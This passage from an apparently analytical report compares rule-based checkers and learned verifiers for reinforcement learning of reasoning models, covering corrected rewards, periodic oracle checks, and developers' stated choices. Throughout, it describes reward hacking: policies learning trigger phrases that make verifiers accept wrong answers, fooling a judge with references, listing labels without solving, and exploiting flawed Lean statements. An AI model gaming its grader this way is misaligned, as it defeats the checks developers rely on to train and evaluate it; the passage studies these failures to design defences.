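Cai and colleagues derived a backward and a forward correction. The backward correction uses the surrogate above and needs both error rates. The forward correction rechecks a sample of rejected answers, reweights the terms of the update, and needs only the false negative rate. They found that training with the forward correction was faster and held up better under heavy noise. With real verifiers, it produced the gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points mentioned earlier.

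El Mansouri and colleagues tested theirs on grade-school problems with two reward models that see no reference answer:

| Policy | Reward model | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |

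To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers. A policy's own mistakes look different from these altered answers, so the false positive rate on them may be higher.

The smaller gains may be partly due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the surrogate with GRPO's ordinary division by the standard deviation, which by their argument should train exactly like the uncorrected reward. It scored 3.7 points lower than the uncorrected reward with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. Because the two methods should be equivalent, the 3.7-point drop is better evidence of how much single runs vary than of their conclusion that the standard deviation needs correcting too.

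The planted random errors described earlier had lowered Qwen3-4B's MATH score by almost 13 points, and the correction recovered fewer than 6 of those points. But on grade-school problems, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, above the 65.7% it scored with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. A simpler explanation is that the clean run's updates were too small and the correction enlarged them.

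All of this assumes that the error rates depend only on whether a rollout is correct, which stops being true if the policy learns to trigger errors. Suppose a developer measures a ρ⁺ of 1% and a ρ⁻ of 10% before training, and the policy then finds a phrase that always makes the verifier accept wrong answers. The surrogate gives a rollout with that phrase a reward of (1 − 0.01)/0.89, or 1.11, so the correction reinforces the exploit slightly more than the raw reward would. Measuring the rates again during training wouldn't help the policy distinguish exploits from correct solutions, because every accepted rollout in a group would still earn the same reward.

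Gupta and Joshi note that neither group tested its correction against an error that the policy could exploit. Wrong reference answers that repeat the model's own mistakes also violate the assumption. When Zhu and Kang trained with half of the references wrong in this way, the forward correction had nearly the same learning curve as plain GRPO, and both runs showed signs of collapse on AIME after 400 steps.

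### Occasional checks by a trusted judge

Using a trusted judge, or oracle, doesn't require knowing in advance what the exploit looks like. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to fix plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

The difference makes sense given how each failure works. In a plateau, the flawed verifier's updates have shrunk almost to zero. The oracle's rewards still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with little to counteract them, so the policy keeps learning on the tenth of its steps that use the oracle.

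In a collapse, the flawed verifier's updates reinforce the trigger. If the oracle replaces the verifier on one step in ten, a worthless response with the trigger still gets an average reward of 0.9, more than a policy gets from solving problems unless it solves over 90% of them. If the oracle replaces it on every second step, the average drops to 0.5, which a good policy can beat. This account is rough because GRPO compares rollouts within a step, not across steps, but it matches the finding that a trigger that worked half the time was not worth exploiting. It may also explain why the policies, which solved only about a fifth of the problems at first, usually kept the trigger in their responses.

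Egashira and colleagues' oracle was a program that could check sums exactly. For math problems with complicated answers, the oracle would have to be a stronger model or a person. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with about 5.3 million responses, checking all the responses from every tenth training step would take about 530,000 trusted verdicts, and from every second step about 2.7 million. A strong model might be able to provide that many, but the policy could then learn to fool it too.

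### Repairs tested during training

Many repairs have improved a policy's scores without showing that they stop exploitation. The last column of this table is the stricter test:

| Repair | Used to train a policy? | Tested where policies exploited the unrepaired reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding truncated answers to the verifier's training data | No | No |
| Fine-tuning a judge on tokens that fool it | Yes | Yes, with ten seeds |
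| Step-by-step judging with majority voting | No | No |
| HERO | Yes | Not shown |
| VeriGate | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected updates | Yes | No |
| Periodic oracle checks | Yes | Yes, with planted errors |

Removing the question from the judge's input falls between these categories. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with an untrained judge that saw only the two answers, and they found no reward hacking. They didn't run the same judge with the question included, so removing the question may not explain that result.

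Gupta and Joshi count seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no repair shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A developer who expects all three would have to combine several repairs, and their gains might not add up.

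## What developers chose and the reasons they gave

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero because its researchers had found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking. Other developers, some of whom reported their work within weeks of DeepSeek, trained neural models to grade answers. DeepSeek's objection applies mainly to models that score a response without a reference answer, so the two choices conflict less than they seem to. The developers also trained on different kinds of problems, which explains much of the disagreement.

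### DeepSeek's reasons

In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, DeepSeek ruled out neural reward models for R1-Zero, whether they score whole responses or single steps. It wrote that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and that retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek made no exception for models that compare an answer with a reference.

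In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek names two kinds of reward that it found robust against hacking. One is a set of rules, and the other is a language model that checks an answer against a known correct one. DeepSeek found the language model particularly effective for answers of a phrase or a single sentence, and much less useful for long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly subjective.

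The revised main text still warns that model-assigned rewards become easier to exploit as training progresses. The warning probably concerns models without a reference answer, since its example of a hard task is writing.

DeepSeek's own use of a judge with references tells us little about reward hacking. In R1's pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 compared some answers with references to help select about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the policy then learned to imitate. A mistake by the judge could put a bad example into the data, but the policy was not repeatedly rewarded based on the judge's verdicts, so it had little opportunity to discover what the judge would wrongly accept.

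DeepSeek gave other reasons for rejecting process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins, or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand. DeepSeek also wrote that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". It found these models good at ranking finished responses, but their benefit in training was too small to justify the compute they needed.

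### Testing the argument

DeepSeek's case for using rules alone can be written as four premises, the last of which it left unstated:

1. Policies hack neural reward models in large-scale training.
2. Keeping a reward model ahead of the policy means retraining it, which takes compute.
3. Retraining complicates the pipeline.
4. Rules can grade the training problems well enough.

DeepSeek gives one example of the reward hacking. Over about 700 training steps, the reward kept rising while the policy solved fewer programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. The plot's scale runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about 8 percentage points. The reward came from a helpfulness model that compares two responses to the same prompt. It is instructed to write its own answer first and judge both responses against it. Because it has no reference answer, the example is evidence about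 preference models, not learned verifiers.

The evidence about learned verifiers comes from other groups and is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' policy fooled a 72-billion-parameter judge that had the reference answer, while Huang and colleagues saw hacking with only one of the learned verifiers they used as rewards. "May suffer" is therefore a fair description of learned verifiers too. "Inevitably" is too strong even for process reward models, since Agrawal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy finished within half a point of its rule-trained counterpart on grade-school problems.

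DeepSeek did use some neural rewards. R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also trained on about 66,000 general prompts, with two reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the revised paper, DeepSeek added these prompts and rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps might have led to hacking. Limiting the steps is an easy precaution, but 400 would not always be few enough. In the runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, where half of the policies collapsed, the exploit took over within about 170 steps.

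The compute premise is about retraining, and running a verifier is a separate expense. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Small learned verifiers lengthened training by 6% in Xu and colleagues' runs and by 25.7% in Huang and colleagues'. The same increases would have added $12,000 to $52,000 to the cost of R1-Zero. That is probably an overestimate. R1-Zero activates 37 billion parameters per token, while the policies in those two studies had about 7 billion, so a small verifier would account for a smaller share of R1-Zero's compute.

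Retraining a verifier that compares answers also takes fairly little compute. Zhao and colleagues' repair needed only 20,000 extra examples. Noticing a new exploit in time is harder. Process reward models need far more compute because they need a label for every step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues note in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) that estimating those labels automatically takes about ten times as many rollouts as grading whole responses.

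DeepSeek's training framework already had a module that loads a reward model and scores rollouts, so running a learned verifier there would have added little complexity. Retraining the verifier during the run would have added more. DeepSeek also found rule-based scoring slow, so it ran the scoring in parallel with other work to hide the delay.

DeepSeek's argument assumes, without saying so, that rules can check the answers. This held because DeepSeek chose problems whose answers rules can check. The answers to its 26,000 math problems are numbers, expressions or equations, and its 22,000 science questions are all multiple-choice. The argument therefore doesn't show that rules would be good enough for the problems DeepSeek left out.

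### Fitting the problems to the rules

Some developers rewrote their problems to have integer answers because these are the easiest for a program to check. *DAPO* (2025) explains that math answers come in so many formats that it is hard to write rules for all of them. Its dataset combines selected problems that had integer answers with others that a language model rewrote. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new version of the problem asks for a + b + c. The dataset has about 17,000 problems, each with an integer reference answer.

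The rewriting avoids parsing errors but can introduce other errors. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new reference is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. A policy that wrongly arrives at (1 + √7)/2 also gets 10 and earns the reward. Another policy might find the right value but write it as (6 + √20)/4, which gives 30 and earns no reward, unless the new question specifies the simplest form. The first error should be rare, because the wrong numbers must happen to have the right sum. The second depends on how carefully the language model worded the question.

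The policy still has to find the original expression before it can add up the parts, so integer answers are a better substitute than multiple choice, where it can work backward from the options.

Cui and colleagues also relied on rules, but they used them to train a neural reward model as well. Their method is called PRIME. They agree with DeepSeek that policies eventually exploit a fixed reward model, because the policy's responses drift away from those the model learned from. Instead of giving up on such models, they update theirs throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the verifier that grades each rollout as rule-based. The reward model learns from those verdicts, and scores each token as follows:

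$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

π_φ is the probability the reward model assigns to token y_t given the earlier tokens, π_ref is the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it, and β is a scaling constant. A token gets a positive score when the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The token scores add up to a score for the whole response, which training pushes toward the verifier's verdict. This makes it possible to train a score for every token from one verdict per response, without step labels.

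Compared with training on the rule-based verdicts alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and improved performance on challenging math problems by 6.9%. Cui and colleagues found it essential to keep updating the process reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of that evidence, a process reward model trained in advance loses accuracy as training goes on. PRIME weakens DeepSeek's claim that retraining takes too much compute, but only for problems that rules can grade, since the rules provide the labels.

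Gupta and Joshi also report that Cui and colleagues call exact match "unhackable". This is nearly right for whole-number answers, because a program doesn't accept an opening phrase or a lone brace as an answer, but it isn't true of every rule-based check. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted for particular examples. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The term "unhackable" also doesn't cover false negatives, which are the main weakness of rule-based checkers in mathematics.

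An exact check can also reward a correct guess. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that some hard problems have simple answers that a policy can reach by bad reasoning. The Kimi team therefore excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For the other problems, it had a model guess the answer without reasoning and dropped any problem the model got right within eight attempts.

This filter reliably removes only the most guessable problems. If each guess has a 25% chance of being right, as with four random options, at least one of eight attempts is correct 90% of the time. If the chance is 5%, at least one is correct only 34% of the time, so about two-thirds of such problems stay in the training set. With 16 rollouts per problem, a policy guessing at that 5% rate would still earn a reward at least once on more than half of them.

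The same awkward formats led developers to different solutions. The table includes *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from ByteDance:

| Report | Who grades math answers | Multiple-choice questions | Answers that are hard to parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules | Kept, for science | Kept expressions and equations |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Rules, or a trained model for free-form answers | Excluded | Sent to the trained model |
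| *DAPO* | Rules | None, since every answer is an integer | Turned into integers |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | A language model | Rewritten without the options | Turned into integers where possible, then graded by the language model |

DeepSeek's science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time, even though the verifier makes no error.

### Developers who chose learned verifiers

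The Kimi team used rules for problems with clear criteria, such as code with test cases. For problems with free-form reference answers, it trained a model that takes the problem, the response's answer and the reference, and predicts whether the two answers match. The team calls this a reward model, but this report calls it a learned verifier. Kimi's report came out in the same month that DeepSeek rejected neural reward models, and the two teams disagreed on how to check answers that rules can't easily compare. Kimi's design assigns each problem to one verifier, whereas a hybrid rechecks answers that the rules reject.

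ByteDance used a language model to grade all its math, physics and chemistry problems, arguing that a language model can judge many kinds of question that rules can't handle. It built two versions. Seed-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer, the policy's answer and principles written by people, and outputs YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons at length before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained Seed-Thinking-Verifier by treating answer checking as another task with a verifiable result, alongside the math problems.

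ByteDance says the reasoning version fixes three problems. The first is inconsistency, since Seed-Verifier sometimes accepted 524288 as a match for 2¹⁹ and sometimes rejected it. The second is unusual cases that need careful analysis. The third is reward hacking, which ByteDance says becomes harder when the verifier reasons in detail.

The accuracy figures support the first two claims. ByteDance tested both verifiers on 456 human-labeled answers, chosen because Seed-Verifier could not judge them consistently. Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, a much wider gap than there would be on ordinary answers. On the training data, Seed-Verifier scored above 98% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier above 99%.

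These tests provide little evidence about hacking, because they measure accuracy on difficult answers, not on answers that a policy has learned to write to fool a verifier. The attack tests described earlier raise some doubt, since reasoning often made a verifier easier to fool. But some of the models in those tests had no special training in checking answers, and Huang and colleagues' models were very small, so ByteDance may be right about its own verifier. ByteDance acknowledges that the reasoning uses a significant amount of GPU time, but considers the more precise rewards worth it.

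ByteDance's researchers also worked to make answers easy to check, although their verifier could read almost anything. They converted some answers to integers. To find wrong reference answers, they had strong reasoning models solve each problem. If the models agreed with one another but not with the reference, or if they needed very little reasoning, the researchers treated the reference as suspect and sent the problem to human experts. This check can catch errors that a verifier can't fix by comparing answers more accurately. It would miss a wrong reference if the models disagreed with one another or all made the same mistake as the reference.

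The choice of checker matters more outside mathematics, where rule-based checkers miss many correct answers. This makes them poorly suited to *General-Reasoner*, a 2025 project to train reasoning in all domains. The project produced General-Verifier, the small reasoning verifier tested in several of the studies above.

In more recent work, developers have mostly chosen a method based on the type of answer. Of the 2026 projects described earlier, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used a language model to check complicated answers, while *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* kept rules for math.

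A developer needs several runs to choose between rule-based matching and a learned verifier by experiment. ByteDance reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning models is so unstable that two runs sometimes differ by up to 10 points. In the direct comparisons, learned verifiers mostly improved scores by 1 to 4 points. Developers therefore have to decide partly on other grounds, such as which answers they want to train on and how much compute they have.

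### Rewards for proofs

DeepSeek and the Kimi team both left proofs out of their training for reasoning. DeepSeek's stated reason was that it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The Kimi team listed proofs among the questions where a model can easily earn a reward with bad reasoning, presumably because the problem already states the conclusion.

One way around this is to have the policy write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program called the kernel checks every step. A survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss presents this kind of training as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. The kernel is very hard to fool, but it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which someone first has to translate from the original problem.

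Suppose the problem is to prove that if x² = 9 and x > 0, then x = 3. If the Lean translation mistakenly has x > 5 instead of x > 0, no number satisfies both conditions. Lean then accepts a proof of any conclusion, even x = 100, because contradictory assumptions imply any statement. A policy could learn to look for such contradictions instead of solving the problems. If the translation leaves out x > 0, the statement is false, since x could be −3. Every rollout then fails, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

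Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five formal benchmarks, 398 of them proved mechanically. The faults included statements that are true for empty reasons, as in the first example, and statements that can't be proved, as in the second. Gupta and Joshi also mention a system that translates final answers into Lean and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. Huang and colleagues' rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 98.8% on their math sets. The test sets differ, but formal proof doesn't seem to improve on rule-based checking for answers that a program can already compare.

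The other approach is to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeek did this in late 2025 for DeepSeekMath-V2, using the proof-scoring model described earlier. By the reasoning in its R1 paper, this is the riskiest kind of reward, because the scoring model has no reference answer and no rule limits what it accepts. But the argument for using rules alone assumed that rules could grade the problems, and they can't grade an informal proof. DeepSeek's objection to neural rewards therefore applied to short answers, where rules were available as an alternative.

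### What closed laboratories disclose

The developers discussed above published technical reports, and most are Chinese companies or academic groups. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI disclosed only limited information about how it trained o1, although team members said they had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. These statements do not establish whether the rewards came from rules, a learned verifier or a mixture.

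General statements about the industry also rest on what laboratories publish. In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that leading models depended mainly on rewards from verifiable outcomes, citing the DeepSeek and Kimi reports. Those reports don't cover laboratories that publish no training details.
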